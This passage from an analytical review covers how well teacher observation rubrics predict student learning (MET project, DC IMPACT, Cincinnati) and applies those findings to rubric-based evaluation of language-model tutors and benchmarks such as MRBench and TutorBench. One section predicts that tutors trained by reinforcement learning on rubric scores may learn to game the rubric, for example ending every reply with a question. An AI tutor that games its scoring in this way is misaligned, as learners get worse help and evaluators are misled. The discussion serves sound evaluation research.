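Of the criteria scored separately, efficient use of lesson time had the highest correlation with value-added scores across all 27 teachers, at 0.45. The raters' overall judgment of mathematical quality correlated at 0.37. Mathematical inquiry and the use of students' ideas showed no clear relationship with value-added scores. Gill and colleagues also found that an orderly, efficient classroom was important, although both studies measured learning with state tests.

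Some of the raters' mistakes may be mistakes in the value-added scores. Even with three years of data, the plausible range for each teacher's score was about 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations of student achievement wide, and most teachers' ranges overlapped. The raters thought that unusual classes might explain two of their errors in District B. In one, they had placed the teacher of a bilingual class in the middle, but the value-added scores put that teacher in the bottom fifth. The other involved a class that began the year 1.29 standard deviations above average and may have had little room to improve on the test. But the raters offered these explanations after seeing the answers, when it is easy to find a reason for any miss.

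### How much of the weakness is noise?

Defenders of observation scores usually argue that noise in both the scores and the measures of student learning may make a strong relationship look weak, an effect called attenuation. The MET project published enough figures to test this argument.

In Kane and Staiger's data, teachers' value-added scores in math correlated at 0.48 from one year to the next. Both years' scores contain errors, so a correlation of this size doesn't prove, as critics often claim, that the scores are too unstable to use. If the errors are independent and a teacher's underlying effect doesn't change, one year's score correlates with that effect at the square root of 0.48, or 0.69. Similarly, batting averages in baseball correlate at 0.58 from one year to the next, but a single year's average correlates at about 0.75 with the player's career average.

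Dividing an observed correlation by 0.69 therefore gives the expected correlation with underlying value-added, the part of a teacher's score that persists. Dividing again by the square root of the observation scores' reliability gives an estimate of what the correlation would be if the ratings had no error. For scores based on one class, the published reliabilities are 0.43 for CLASS, 0.40 for the Framework for Teaching, 0.42 for UTOP and 0.20 for the Mathematical Quality of Instruction. These are lower than the reliabilities for four lessons, presumably because the project filmed only two lessons in each class. For CLASS, the result is 0.17 ÷ (0.69 × √0.43), or about 0.37.

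| Rubric (math) | Observed correlation | Corrected for noise in value-added | Corrected for noise in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLASS | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Framework for Teaching | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| UTOP | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Mathematical Quality of Instruction | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.36 |

The defense is partly right, because noise cuts the observed correlation in math by more than half. The Mathematical Quality of Instruction, which looked like the weakest rubric, predicts value-added about as well as the others after correcting for its very low reliability. But with a correlation of 0.30 to 0.40, even error-free ratings would account for only 9% to 16% of the variance in underlying value-added. If the true correlation for CLASS were 0.80, the observed correlation would have been about 0.36 instead of 0.17.

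The comparison with the previous year's gains supports a similar conclusion, but the correlations vary more. Corrected using the reliabilities for four lessons, they range from 0.19 for the Mathematical Quality of Instruction to 0.43 for UTOP. In English, the same method gives only about 0.11 to 0.15, so the relationship remains weak even after correcting for attenuation, at least with state tests as the outcome.

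These corrections could also be too large. Guarino and Stacy point out that they assume value-added scores are unbiased and have errors unrelated to the teacher's true effect. Both assumptions are doubtful when schools don't assign students to teachers at random. Comparing different classes removes the effect of one rowdy group, but it doesn't help if a principal gives the same teacher difficult classes every year.

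Gill and colleagues found direct evidence that the makeup of a class can change its teacher's observation score, using classes that the MET project randomly assigned to teachers in its second year. In English lessons, they estimated that a class with 25 percentage points more racial or ethnic minority students would move a teacher from the 50th percentile on CLASS to about the 43rd. A class whose earlier English results were a quarter of a standard deviation below average would move a teacher from the 50th percentile on the Framework for Teaching to about the 45th. They found no effect for PLATO and no consistent effect in math. The experiment can't show whether the rubrics are unfair to these teachers or the teachers teach such classes less well. Either way, if value-added models don't fully adjust for the same differences between classes, observation scores and value-added scores will correlate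 for reasons other than the teacher's skill.

Even a perfect observer might miss much of what raises test results. Hill and colleagues mention test preparation, which teachers often do at times of year when nobody is observing. They also suggest that a practice may work only at the right moment and with the right students, whereas rubrics mostly record whether the practice occurred. For example, an observer might credit a teacher for asking an open question without knowing that the class needed an explanation.

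### Objections to value-added as the yardstick

Correcting for noise still treats test gains as the right outcome. Rubric scores could correlate weakly with them because the test covers only part of what teachers are trying to teach.

The MET project gave some students a second test in each subject. The math test, the Balanced Assessment in Mathematics, had longer problems meant to test conceptual understanding. The English test was an open-ended version of the Stanford 9 reading test, in which students explain their answers in writing. *Gathering Feedback for Teaching* reports that observation scores in English were considerably more strongly related to gains on this written test than to gains on the state tests. It attributes the difference to state tests mostly using multiple-choice questions about reading, while many teachers in these grades also teach writing. If so, the choice of test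 is part of the reason that observation scores in English were only very weakly related to state test gains.

In math, the choice of test changes which rubric looks best. On the state tests, CLASS had the largest gap between top-quarter and bottom-quarter teachers, at 0.10 standard deviations. On the conceptual test, it had the smallest, at 0.05, and UTOP had the largest, at 0.11. Some of these differences may be due to chance, but a district that chose its rubric by the correlation with state test results might well choose a different one if it used the conceptual test.

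Parents also want children to enjoy school and work hard. When the MET project sorted teachers by their Framework for Teaching scores, students of top-quarter teachers reported enjoying class 0.16 standard deviations more than students of bottom-quarter teachers. That is more than twice the gap in state math gains. The gap in enjoyment was only 0.03 when teachers were sorted by their scores on the Mathematical Quality of Instruction, which concentrates on the mathematics in the lesson.

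Blazar and Kraft (2017), in *Teacher and Teaching Effects on Students' Attitudes and Behaviors*, found that upper elementary teachers had large effects on students' confidence in math and on their happiness and behavior in class. Teachers' emotional support and classroom organization predicted these outcomes. The teachers who raised test scores most were often not the ones who most improved attitudes and behavior, so no single outcome can measure everything that people expect of a good teacher.

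Guarino and Stacy question the emphasis on checking observations against test gains, since observers may notice valuable teaching that the tests don't capture. That possibility is a good reason not to dismiss a rubric for correlating weakly with a state test, but it doesn't show that the rubric predicts some other kind of learning. Someone who claims that a rubric measures how well teachers develop students' reasoning still needs to compare it with a test of reasoning, and the gaps on the conceptual math test were about as modest as those on the state tests.

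### Combining ratings with other measures

Combining measures may work better than using any one alone if each captures something different. The MET project combined observation scores, value-added scores and Tripod, a survey in which students describe their teacher's practice. *A Composite Estimator of Effective Teaching* (Mihaly and colleagues, 2013) sets out the statistical method, and *Have We Identified Effective Teachers?* (Kane, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2013) uses it to predict the gains of other students taught by the same teachers.

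The method chooses weights by regression. The researchers took all three measures from 2009–10 and found the weights that best predicted the same teachers' value-added scores in 2008–09:

predicted value-added = constant + (a × value-added score) + (b × survey score) + (c × observation score)

They also allowed for the teacher's experience and whether the teacher had a master's degree. They adjusted the survey and observation scores for students' backgrounds. This changed the observation scores little, since the adjusted and unadjusted versions correlated at 0.95.

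The equation gives noisy measures small weights. When elementary math value-added was the only measure in it, the weight was about 0.40. If a teacher's students did 0.20 standard deviations better than expected one year, the equation would predict an advantage of only 0.08 in another year. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage because it pulls extreme scores toward the average in proportion to how much they fluctuate.

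Observation scores from the Framework for Teaching were useful predictors on their own. In elementary math, one extra point on the four-point scale predicted an extra 0.11 standard deviations of achievement. When the equation also included value-added and survey scores, that weight fell to 0.04, no longer distinguishable from zero. The weight was slightly negative in middle school math and remained statistically significant only in middle school English, where it was 0.06. So if a school already had a teacher's earlier test gains, watching four lessons added almost nothing to its forecast of future gains in math.

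Predicting gains is only one possible aim. The next table, from Kane and Staiger, compares two ways of weighting the three measures in math. "Predictive weights" are the weights that best predict state test gains in another class. The last three columns give the gaps between top-quarter and bottom-quarter teachers, measured in student standard deviations.

| Measure | Correlation with underlying value-added | Reliability | State math test | Conceptual math test | Enjoyment of class |
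|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework for Teaching | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Student survey | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.57 |
| Value-added | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.46 |
| All three, predictive weights | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.37 |

Predictive weights raised the correlation only slightly, from 0.69 for value-added alone to 0.72. Equal weights lowered it to 0.59 but produced a more reliable score, largely because the student survey was the most reliable of the three measures. Equal weights were also better at identifying teachers whose students enjoyed class, partly because the questions about enjoyment came from the same survey, though different students answered them.

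A more reliable composite can therefore be a worse predictor. A district that wants to forecast state test results should give value-added most of the weight and accept more fluctuation from year to year. Equal weights make sense if it wants a stable score that also reflects students' experience, but they predict test gains somewhat less accurately. When UTOP replaced the Framework for Teaching, predictive weights also reduced the gap on the conceptual math test from 0.13 to 0.08.

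Jesse Rothstein and William Mathis, who reviewed the project's final papers in 2013, doubted that the data could settle how to weight the measures. They argued that each measure captures a distinct part of teaching, so the weights depend on which parts people consider most important. That seems right, because regression can find the best weights for predicting a particular outcome, but a district still has to decide which outcome it cares about.

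### The random-assignment test

All these correlations could be misleading if some teachers regularly get students who would have improved anyway. Value-added models can't adjust for traits that schools don't record, such as motivation or help from parents. The MET project used an experiment to try to remove this problem.

In the summer of 2010, participating schools drew up class lists for groups of two or more teachers of the same grade and subject. The principal had to agree that any teacher in the group could teach any of the classes. Analysts at the RAND Corporation then assigned the lists at random. The main experiment included 1,181 teachers in grades 4 to 8. Kane and colleagues had already predicted each teacher's effect from the combined measure, so they could compare the predictions with the new students' achievement at the end of the year.

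Many students did not stay with the teacher they had been assigned. Some changed schools or classes, some teachers left or taught different courses, and some schools ignored the random assignment. The share of students who stayed ranged from 66% in Dallas to 27% in Memphis. Comparing students by the teacher they actually had would have brought back the original problem, because students had not moved at random.

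The researchers instead used a method called instrumental variables, which relies only on the random assignment. Suppose the predicted effects of two teachers differ by 0.10 standard deviations. In the study as a whole, only about 30% of such differences remained after students had moved, so the two assigned groups would end up with actual teachers whose predicted effects differed by 0.03. The estimate is a ratio:

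estimate = difference in achievement between the assigned groups ÷ difference in the predicted effects of their actual teachers

If the group assigned to the better teacher finishes 0.03 ahead, as predicted, the ratio is 1. If it finishes only 0.015 ahead, the ratio is 0.5 because the predicted lead was twice the actual one. The method assumes that assignment to a teacher affects students' results only through the teacher they actually have. Its estimate applies to the classes that followed the assignment, which may differ from those that didn't.

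On average, the predictions were about right. When the researchers sorted teachers into 20 groups by predicted effect, students of teachers in the higher groups achieved more in both math and English, by about the expected amount. Students also gained on the more demanding tests, by about 0.7 standard deviations for each standard deviation of predicted gain on the state tests, although only students who stayed in the project's classrooms took the more demanding tests.

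This is good evidence that the combined measure can identify groups of more effective teachers within a school, but much weaker evidence about any one teacher. Some teachers in the bottom tenth of predictions had students who gained more than the students of teachers with much better predictions. The experiment can't show whether the measure is fair to teachers in different schools, because the researchers could not move students or teachers between schools.

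Rothstein and Mathis were less convinced even by the results within schools. They argued that the experiment could not settle whether value-added scores are biased, because too many students had left their assigned teachers and too many students and teachers had not taken part. If its assumptions hold, the ratio corrects for students who moved, but it can't show what would have happened in the schools that ignored the assignment. The close match between predicted and actual gains makes a large bias unlikely in the classes that complied, but it is unclear whether the same is true elsewhere.

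The experiment provides even less evidence about observation rubrics, because observation scores had so little weight in the predictions. A combined measure that is mostly value-added could pass this test even if its observation scores were useless. Garrett and Steinberg (2015), in *Examining Teacher Effectiveness Using Classroom Observation Scores*, therefore used the same random assignment to study the Framework for Teaching by itself. Students changing classes again limited what they could conclude about how much having a higher-rated teacher affects learning.

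The best-supported claim about observation scores alone is that higher-rated teachers tend to have somewhat larger gains with other students. A district could reasonably use the scores to check whether higher ratings on its rubric go with larger gains, or to compare large groups of teachers. A low rating would give it little basis for telling a particular teacher that their students will learn less.

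A district's own observation scores may not work as well as those of the MET project's trained raters. *Gathering Feedback for Teaching* advises school systems to keep checking, with their own data, that students of teachers with higher observation scores also make larger gains on average. People can apply a good rubric badly, and scores can become distorted once jobs depend on them. Tennessee's education department, for example, collects observation results from every district and compares them with teachers' value-added scores to find places where the two don't match.

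## What the teacher findings predict for language models

None of this research involved software. To apply it to a tutoring chatbot, an evaluator first has to decide what corresponds to the teacher, the lesson, the class and the observer.

| In a school | In tutoring software | What counts as a new one |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | A model together with its system prompt | A different model, version or system prompt |
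| Lesson | A conversation | Another conversation, even one with the same opening question |
| Class | A population of learners | Learners of a different age, ability or motivation |
| Observer | A human rater, or a model judge together with its prompt | Another person, another judge model or a reworded prompt |

The system prompt is the set of instructions a developer gives a model before the learner writes anything. It is part of the "teacher" because the same model may give hints under one system prompt and full solutions under another. Running the same judge on the same conversation again is like having one principal watch a video twice. It reduces careless errors but not lasting bias, so it doesn't count as adding an observer.

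The class is the loosest match to chatbot tutoring, because a teacher's 25 students sit in one room and affect one another, while a chatbot usually works with one learner at a time. Who the learners are still matters, because a tutor that does well with confident adults may do badly with twelve-year-olds who answer every question with "I don't know".

With this mapping, the teacher research suggests five predictions:

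1. Single ratings will be unstable. One rater's score for one conversation will be a poor guide to how the tutor usually teaches.
2. Agreement between raters will overstate validity. Raters may agree closely on scores that have little to do with learning.
3. Separate criteria will collapse into one impression. A tutor that raters like will score well on everything.
4. Rubric scores will relate only weakly to learning gain.
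5. Scores used as targets will improve faster than learning does.

The MET project provides little evidence about what happens when ratings become targets, because nothing depended on the scores its raters gave. School systems that attached consequences to ratings provide better evidence.

### When teachers' ratings had consequences

In 2009 The New Teacher Project, a nonprofit, reported that most school districts rated fewer than 1% of teachers unsatisfactory, although 81% of administrators could name an ineffective teacher in their school. The Obama administration then used grants and waivers from federal rules to get states to evaluate teachers more rigorously. For *Revisiting The Widget Effect*, Kraft and Gilmour (2017) collected ratings from 24 states that had changed their evaluation systems. In the median state, evaluators rated about 3% of teachers below "proficient". Only two states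 put more than 1% in the lowest category.

Kraft and Gilmour also surveyed evaluators in a large urban district. In the new system's first year, the evaluators thought 27.1% of their teachers were below proficient and predicted they would rate 23.6% that way, but they rated 6.6% that way. Two years later, they thought 19.1% were below proficient and gave 6.3% such a rating.

Interviews with 24 principals suggested why some avoid giving low ratings. Fourteen mentioned a lack of time, since a low rating meant more observations and a detailed improvement plan. Some wanted to encourage a promising new teacher, and others feared that a replacement would be worse. One avoided a negative evaluation because the teacher had already agreed to leave. These pressures all act on the rater, so a teacher could receive a higher rating without changing anything in the classroom.

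This study covers a single point in time, so it can't show whether the consequences pushed ratings up. Stecher, Holtzman and colleagues (2018) followed ratings and student results over several years in *Improving Teaching Effectiveness*, their evaluation of the Intensive Partnerships, a Gates Foundation initiative in three school districts, including Hillsborough County, and four charter school networks. Each site combined observation scores with students' achievement growth and used the result in decisions about pay, training and dismissal. The reforms cost $597 million between 2009 and 2016.

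The share of teachers in the top categories rose over time, and by the end most sites classified only 1% to 2% as ineffective. *Intensive Partnerships for Effective Teaching Enhanced How Teachers Are Evaluated* (Stecher, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019), a later summary, cites some evidence that observers had become more generous. Meanwhile, achievement and graduation rates were mostly no better than at similar schools outside the initiative. High school English results improved in Pittsburgh and the charter networks, but the charter networks did worse in math in grades 3 to 8.

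Rising scores with flat outcomes match the fifth prediction, but this evaluation can't establish the cause. Three of the four states introduced their own evaluation rules with consequences at the same time, so the comparison schools were under some of the same pressure. The sites also never fully carried out their plans for staffing, training and pay, so the ratings might have been reasonably accurate but not used enough.

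The broadest evidence comes from *Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale* (Bleiberg, Brunner and colleagues, 2025), which estimates the effect of teacher evaluation reforms by using differences in when states adopted them. On average, the reforms had no detectable effect on achievement, and the estimates rule out average gains of 0.017 standard deviations or more. The working paper (Bleiberg, Brunner and colleagues, 2023) covers reforms in 44 states and Washington, DC, and finds little sign that more rigorous systems did better. The average may hide some successes, since The Hechinger Report wrote of an earlier draft that student performance rose in about six states and fell in about six others.

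This is strong evidence that the reforms didn't raise achievement nationally, but weaker evidence about what happens when people pursue a score, because many teachers had little reason to pursue a higher one. Districts rarely dismissed anyone for a low rating, and where states linked ratings to pay, the bonuses were often small.

### When evaluation did help students

Cincinnati's public schools evaluated most of their experienced teachers only once every five years. In that year, a trained peer observed the teacher three times and an administrator observed once, using a rubric based on the Framework for Teaching. In *The Effect of Evaluation on Teacher Performance*, Taylor and Tyler (2012) compared the same teachers before, during and after their first evaluation. The district had scheduled that evaluation long in advance, so teachers couldn't delay it until they had an unusually good class.

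*Can Teacher Evaluation Improve Teaching?*, the researchers' account for a wider audience in Education Next, gives the results for 105 teachers. Their students' math scores were about 0.05 standard deviations higher during the evaluation year and 0.11 higher in later years, though the 0.05 estimate was not consistently significant. The weakest teachers improved most. Reading scores did not improve.

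The Cincinnati evaluation scored only teaching practice, not student achievement, so the researchers could compare the two. The gains grew after the observers had left, which makes it unlikely that teachers were only performing for them. More than 90% of final scores fell in the top two categories, but evaluators were less lenient on individual items. Taylor and Tyler suspect that this detailed feedback mattered more than the final score.

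Burgess, Rawal and Taylor (2020), in *Teacher peer observation and student test scores*, randomly assigned half of 82 English secondary schools to a program in which teachers observed and scored their colleagues, without any formal consequences. Students in those schools scored 0.073 standard deviations higher on national math and English exams. Departments that completed nearly twice as many observations did no better, and the observers' own students gained at least as much as the students of the teachers they observed. Watching and discussing lessons may therefore have mattered more than receiving an accurate score.

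This result is less secure because an independent evaluation of the same trial disagreed with it. SecEd's *Research casts doubt on US observation approach* reports that the evaluators found no extra progress on average in combined English and math scores. One of the trial's designers replied in Schools Week that many schools had done very few observations. But Burgess and colleagues' estimate of 0.073 also includes every school assigned to the program, so low participation alone can't explain why the two analyses differ.

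The stakes were much higher in Washington, DC, where the IMPACT system gave each teacher a score from 100 to 400. Teachers who scored below 175 lost their jobs immediately, and others below 250 would lose theirs if they didn't improve within a year. A score of 350 or more earned a bonus of up to $25,000, and two in a row brought a permanent raise. *Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance* (Dee and Wyckoff, 2013) compared teachers just above and just below these cutoffs, who should otherwise be similar.

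The threat of dismissal had no detectable effect on scores at first. After the district had dismissed teachers for two low ratings in a row, threatened teachers who stayed scored 12.6 points higher the next year than those just above the cutoff, or 0.27 standard deviations of teachers' scores. Their value-added scores rose too. Among top teachers who could earn a permanent raise, scores rose by 10.9 points, but the increase came from the parts that raters scored, and value-added did not detectably improve.

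Dee and Wyckoff doubt that favoritism explains the gains among top teachers, because principals and outside observers gave similar increases. This is a good argument against bias by principals, but it doesn't rule out teachers learning to satisfy the rubric, which would raise their scores from both. Student learning may also have improved undetected, since only about 300 teachers in this comparison had value-added scores.

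The What Works Clearinghouse (2014), a federal service that reviews education research, gave another reason for caution. It decided the working paper didn't meet its standards because the paper lacked information about which teachers had left and whether the groups were similar at the start. The published version, Dee and Wyckoff (2015), reports the same main estimates.

These studies suggest that when a score becomes a target, it will improve by more than the learning gains justify. They don't support a prediction that learning will always stay flat. Ratings can help when teachers use them as detailed feedback, and strong incentives can improve both scores and learning, at least when learning is part of the score.

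### What changes when the teacher is a model

Studies of software tutors avoid several obstacles that the teacher studies faced. A developer can run a tutor thousands of times, give every tutor the same problems and assign learners at random. But evaluators usually have only a few models to compare, and developers keep replacing them with new versions and can train a model directly on rubric scores.

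Rerunning a tutor doesn't make a single rating more reliable, but it makes many ratings easy to collect. Giving every tutor the same problems also helps a little, because no tutor gets an easier topic. But the tutors a school is choosing between may be very similar, which would make ratings less reliable. On the Framework for Teaching, one rating had a reliability of 0.37, meaning that 37% of the variance in ratings came from differences between teachers and 63% from error. If tutors differed half as much as those teachers, with the same error, the variance between them would be a quarter as large, and reliability would fall to 9.25 ÷ (9.25 + 63), or 0.13.

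Rating more conversations won't correct a judge's bias toward a particular tutor. If tutoring scores divided as in the rough Hillsborough estimate (51% lasting differences, 25% rater bias), one judge's ratings could not exceed a reliability of 0.67, even with 10,000 conversations per tutor. Averaging the ratings of four judges with unrelated biases could raise this limit to 51 ÷ (51 + 25/4), or 0.89. Researchers might need to repeat all these ratings when the developer changes the model.

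The prediction that single ratings are unstable would be wrong if a generalizability study found a reliability of 0.80 or more for one conversation scored by one rater. The study would have to use tutors that schools might realistically choose between. No rubric in the MET project reached that level, even with four lessons.

The warning about rater agreement probably applies even more strongly to models. A developer can reword a judge's prompt until its scores match those of human raters, or run the same judge repeatedly and get nearly identical scores. Two judge models may also agree because they learned from similar text and both favor, say, long and friendly replies. Randomly assigning learners won't remove a preference that all the judges share, but it does let researchers check the ratings against learning. The prediction would be wrong if criteria with high agreement usually also predicted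 learning gain strongly.

Model judges may be less prone than human raters to letting one impression affect every score. A developer can have a judge score each criterion in a separate run, without access to the other scores. This prevents one score from directly influencing another, but a confident tone could still raise all of them.

With language models, evaluators can also run a test for halo effects that Kane and Staiger couldn't run on teachers. They can add mathematical errors to the tutor's replies in a set of conversations and leave the tone and questions unchanged. If the scores for encouragement fall along with the scores for accuracy, raters are probably letting one impression affect both. If changes like this consistently affected only the relevant score, the prediction would be wrong, even if good tutors still tended to do well on every criterion.

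Random assignment is the biggest advantage for measuring the link with learning. The MET project's experiment was much weaker because students changed classes, whereas a tutoring platform can assign a learner at login and record which tutor the learner used. Random assignment also keeps any tutor from systematically getting the strongest students, and with enough learners per tutor, the outcome measure becomes very reliable. Differences between classes then don't distort the comparison, as long as weaker learners don't give up on one tutor more often than another. Removing noise should raise the observed correlation, but there is no obvious reason to expect a stronger underlying relationship than the one for teachers.

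The small number of tutors is a serious problem. With five tutors and an observed correlation of 0.30, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.8 to 0.9. Researchers would need about 85 tutors to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true correlation of 0.30 from zero. They could create that many by varying the system prompt, but variants of one model may not differ in the ways that separate products do.

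Comparing individual conversations would give a much larger sample, but a capable student can make a conversation look better and also score higher on the test afterwards, even if the tutor contributed nothing.

The prediction of a weak relationship would be wrong if tutors' average rubric scores and their learners' gains had a correlation of about 0.70 or more in a study that randomly assigned learners to many tutors. Rubric scores would then account for about half of the variation in learning gains between tutors. For teachers, the corrected correlations in math were mostly 0.30 to 0.40.

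The fifth prediction is considerably more likely to hold for models than for teachers, because developers can train models on the rubric. A teacher in Cincinnati received feedback from four observations in a year. A developer can have a judge score many thousands of replies, then use reinforcement learning, a training method that makes high-scoring behavior more likely. If the rubric gives credit for guiding questions, the tutor may learn to end every reply with one, even when the student needs an explanation or has already solved the equation.

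The principals' reasons for rating teachers generously mostly don't apply to a model judge, which has no staff to keep happy. But a developer that chooses both the rubric and the judge for its own product has an interest in a high score.

Scores can improve faster than learning even if nobody games the rubric. Suppose a developer writes 20 system prompts, rates one conversation with each and keeps the prompt with the highest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of the 20 will be about 1.87 standard deviations above average. With a reliability of 0.37, that prompt's expected advantage in new conversations is 0.37 × 1.87, or 0.69 standard deviations on the same scale. If the true correlation between rubric scores and learning is 0.30, its expected advantage in learning is 0.30 × √0.37 × 1.87, or 0.34 standard deviations of the differences in learning between prompts.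 Rating more conversations per prompt would reduce the effect of luck on the scores but wouldn't raise the true correlation.

To test this prediction, a developer would first measure how much learning usually goes with a higher score. In Cincinnati, students of teachers who scored one standard deviation higher did 0.09 standard deviations better in math. If untrained tutors showed the same relationship, and training then raised one tutor's score by two standard deviations, its learners should do about 0.18 standard deviations better than before. A much smaller improvement would support the prediction, and repeated improvements of 0.18 or more would refute it. The developer should estimate the initial relationship from scores averaged over many conversations, because noisy scores would make the relationship look weaker and the expected improvement too small. There is good reason to expect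 less improvement than the relationship implies, because tutors that ask better questions may also make fewer mathematical mistakes, and training a tutor to ask questions won't correct its mathematics.

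## Rubrics for language-model tutors and how far raters agree

Most evaluations of language-model tutors score a single reply to a student who has just made a mistake, like the two replies in the algebra example. The evaluations differ in who writes the criteria, who applies them and how the scores are combined. These choices can matter as much as how closely the raters agree. The published results also allow a first check on some of the predictions from the teacher research.

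### Eight questions about one reply

*Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2024) introduced MRBench, a set of 192 short mathematics conversations that each end with a student's mistake or confusion. Sixty come from real online tutoring of elementary school children. In the other 132, a human teacher tutored a simulated student. Seven language models each wrote the tutor's next reply, limited to one sentence, and the set also includes replies by human tutors.

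Raters answer eight questions about each reply, usually with "yes", "to some extent" or "no". A tutor's score on a question is the percentage of its replies that receive the desired label, so replies labelled "to some extent" don't count toward it. The four raters had postgraduate degrees in computer science. Maurya and colleagues did not require teaching experience, reasoning that raters only had to understand middle school mathematics and judge the replies as a potential user would. We therefore can't infer from the raters' agreement that experienced teachers would accept the criteria.

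The table shows how the two algebra replies might score. The student had turned 2(x + 3) into 2x + 3. The explaining reply tells the student that the 2 multiplies both terms and that x is 4, while the guiding reply asks the student to try x = 1 in both expressions.

| Question | Desired label | Explaining reply | Guiding reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the tutor recognize a mistake? | Yes | Yes | Yes, or to some extent |
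| Does the reply point to the mistake and its location? | Yes | Yes | Yes, or to some extent |
| Does it reveal the final answer? | No | Yes | No |
| Does it offer correct and relevant guidance? | Yes | Yes | Yes, or to some extent |
| Is it clear what the student should do next? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Is it consistent with what the student said? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What is the tone? | Encouraging | Neutral | Neutral |
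| Does it sound natural? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The explaining reply gets five desired labels. A generous rater would give the guiding reply seven, because it puts the student's expression next to the original one and the different results will expose the error. A stricter rater could object that the tutor never says that anything is wrong, or why. MRBench's definition of guidance allows the label "to some extent" for incomplete help, so this rater could give the guiding reply only four desired labels. Both raters would have followed the definitions carefully, but if they added up the labels, they would rank the two replies in opposite orders.

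MRBench keeps the eight scores separate. Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025), in *MathTutorBench*, did add up the labels, in order to train a reward model, a small language model that gives each reply a number for teaching quality. They paired MRBench replies to the same conversation and marked the one with more desired labels as better. They also added pairs from another dataset in which a teacher's probing question counted as better than a written solution. Training on about 8,100 pairs adjusted the model to make this quantity small:

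loss = −log σ(score of better reply − score of worse reply − margin)

Here σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the margin can reflect how many more desired labels the better reply has. The loss shrinks as the better reply's score increases relative to the other's. In a pair like the two algebra replies, how strictly one rater applied "to some extent" would determine which reply the model learns to score higher.

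Macina and colleagues tested the reward model on 482 replies by novice tutors that experts had rewritten. It scored the expert's version higher 84% of the time, while general-purpose models acting as judges did so less than 70% of the time. But the two versions may be fairly easy to tell apart. In the MRBench conversations from the same source, 68% of the experts' replies offered full guidance, compared with 12% of the novices'. The reward model might do much worse at ranking two competent tutors.

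### How reliable is one score?

The MRBench percentages allow a rough estimate of how much a single score depends on the tutor. If a tutor gets the desired label with probability p, a single hit-or-miss score varies around the tutor's average with variance p(1 − p). For recognizing mistakes, this error variance averages 0.127 over the seven language models. The variance between the models' underlying rates is about 0.057, so:

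reliability of one score = 0.057 ÷ (0.057 + 0.127) = 0.31

The same calculation gives 0.18 for guidance, 0.17 for making the next step clear and 0.09 for not revealing the answer. The score for a single lesson on the Framework for Teaching had a reliability of 0.37, so one reply is no better a measure of a tutor than one lesson is of a teacher. These estimates are slightly too low for comparing tutors on the same conversation, because they count differences in difficulty between conversations as error.

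Even the reliability of 0.31 depends heavily on one weak model, Phi-3, which recognized 29% of mistakes while the other six models recognized between 63% and 94%. Without Phi-3, the tutors are more alike and the reliability falls to about 0.11.

Averaging over all 192 conversations raises the reliability for recognizing mistakes to about 0.99 with all seven models. The first prediction, that single ratings will be unstable, looks correct, but developers can easily fix the problem by averaging. The average still only describes conversations like those in the sample. GPT-4 avoided giving away the answer in 53% of conversations overall, but the figure was 66% for the longer middle school conversations and only 26% for the short elementary ones, where a hint about a one-step problem can easily reveal the whole answer.

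### Criteria written for each problem

*TutorBench* (Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, 2025) replaces general questions with separate criteria for each problem. Its 1,490 samples cover high school and Advanced Placement courses in six science and mathematics subjects, and 828 include an image of a student's work. The tutor has to clear up a confusion, assess a solution or give a hint. For each sample, a subject expert wrote an ideal reply and then derived between 3 and 39 pass-or-fail criteria from it, 15,220 in all. Claude Sonnet 4 judges the tutor's replies against these criteria.

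Critical criteria have a weight of 5 and others a weight of 1. Serious faults, such as revealing the answer when the task is to give a hint, have a weight of −5. The score is:

score = sum of the weights of all criteria met ÷ sum of the positive weights

Suppose an expert wrote three criteria for the algebra problem: the reply points out that the 2 also multiplies the 3 (weight 5), it gives the student something to do next (weight 1), and it states the final answer (weight −5). The explaining reply would score (5 − 5) ÷ 6, or 0. The guiding reply would score 6 ÷ 6, or 1, if the judge accepts that the comparison points out the error, and 1 ÷ 6, or 0.17, if not. The judge still has to make the difficult decision without the "to some extent" label, and here the weights make it count for more.

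Srinivasa and colleagues kept only samples on which at least three of five leading models scored below 50%. The best model they tested in 2025 scored 56%, but because the samples were selected for difficulty, that score doesn't measure how well the model handles ordinary tutoring. Such a benchmark can help a developer compare tutors, but it can't show whether any of them is good enough to release.

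*MMTutorBench* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests tutors on images of partly finished handwritten solutions, taken from 770 points in mathematics videos where students often get stuck. The tutor must identify the key observation, name the next operation and carry it out, without solving the rest. The judge awards one point each for these three tasks, for staying within the current step, for brevity and for coherence. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted problem-specific criteria for the first four, based on the video teacher's explanation. People checked all of these criteria and corrected about 13%.

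This rubric would probably reverse the order of the algebra replies. If the reference answer is to multiply out the bracket, the explaining reply loses only the point for staying within the current step, because it goes on to find x. The guiding reply could lose all four problem-specific points because it never mentions multiplying out.

OpenAI's study mode, a version of ChatGPT designed for learning, lost points on one benchmark for doing too little and on another for doing too much. Srinivasa and colleagues gave the GPT-5 version 47%, compared with 55% for ordinary GPT-5, partly because it often stopped partway and asked the student a question. Yang and colleagues found that the GPT-4o version stayed within the current step in 11% of its replies, compared with 29% for ordinary GPT-4o. Better rater agreement wouldn't settle which benchmark defines good tutoring correctly.

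### What the agreement figures show

In *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment*, Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues (2025) had six people rate replies on four of MRBench's dimensions. In *When Help is Unhelpful*, Zhang, Ross and colleagues released a 2026 preview of a benchmark called TutorMoments. Experienced mathematics teachers judged whether particular moments in real tutoring sessions needed scaffolding (temporary support that makes a task more accessible) or pushing for rigor (asking for harder work or more explanation). The next table shows how far raters agreed with one another.

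| Source | What people judged | Sample | Statistic | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maurya and colleagues | All eight MRBench dimensions | 40 conversations, 2 raters each | Average Cohen's kappa | 0.71 |
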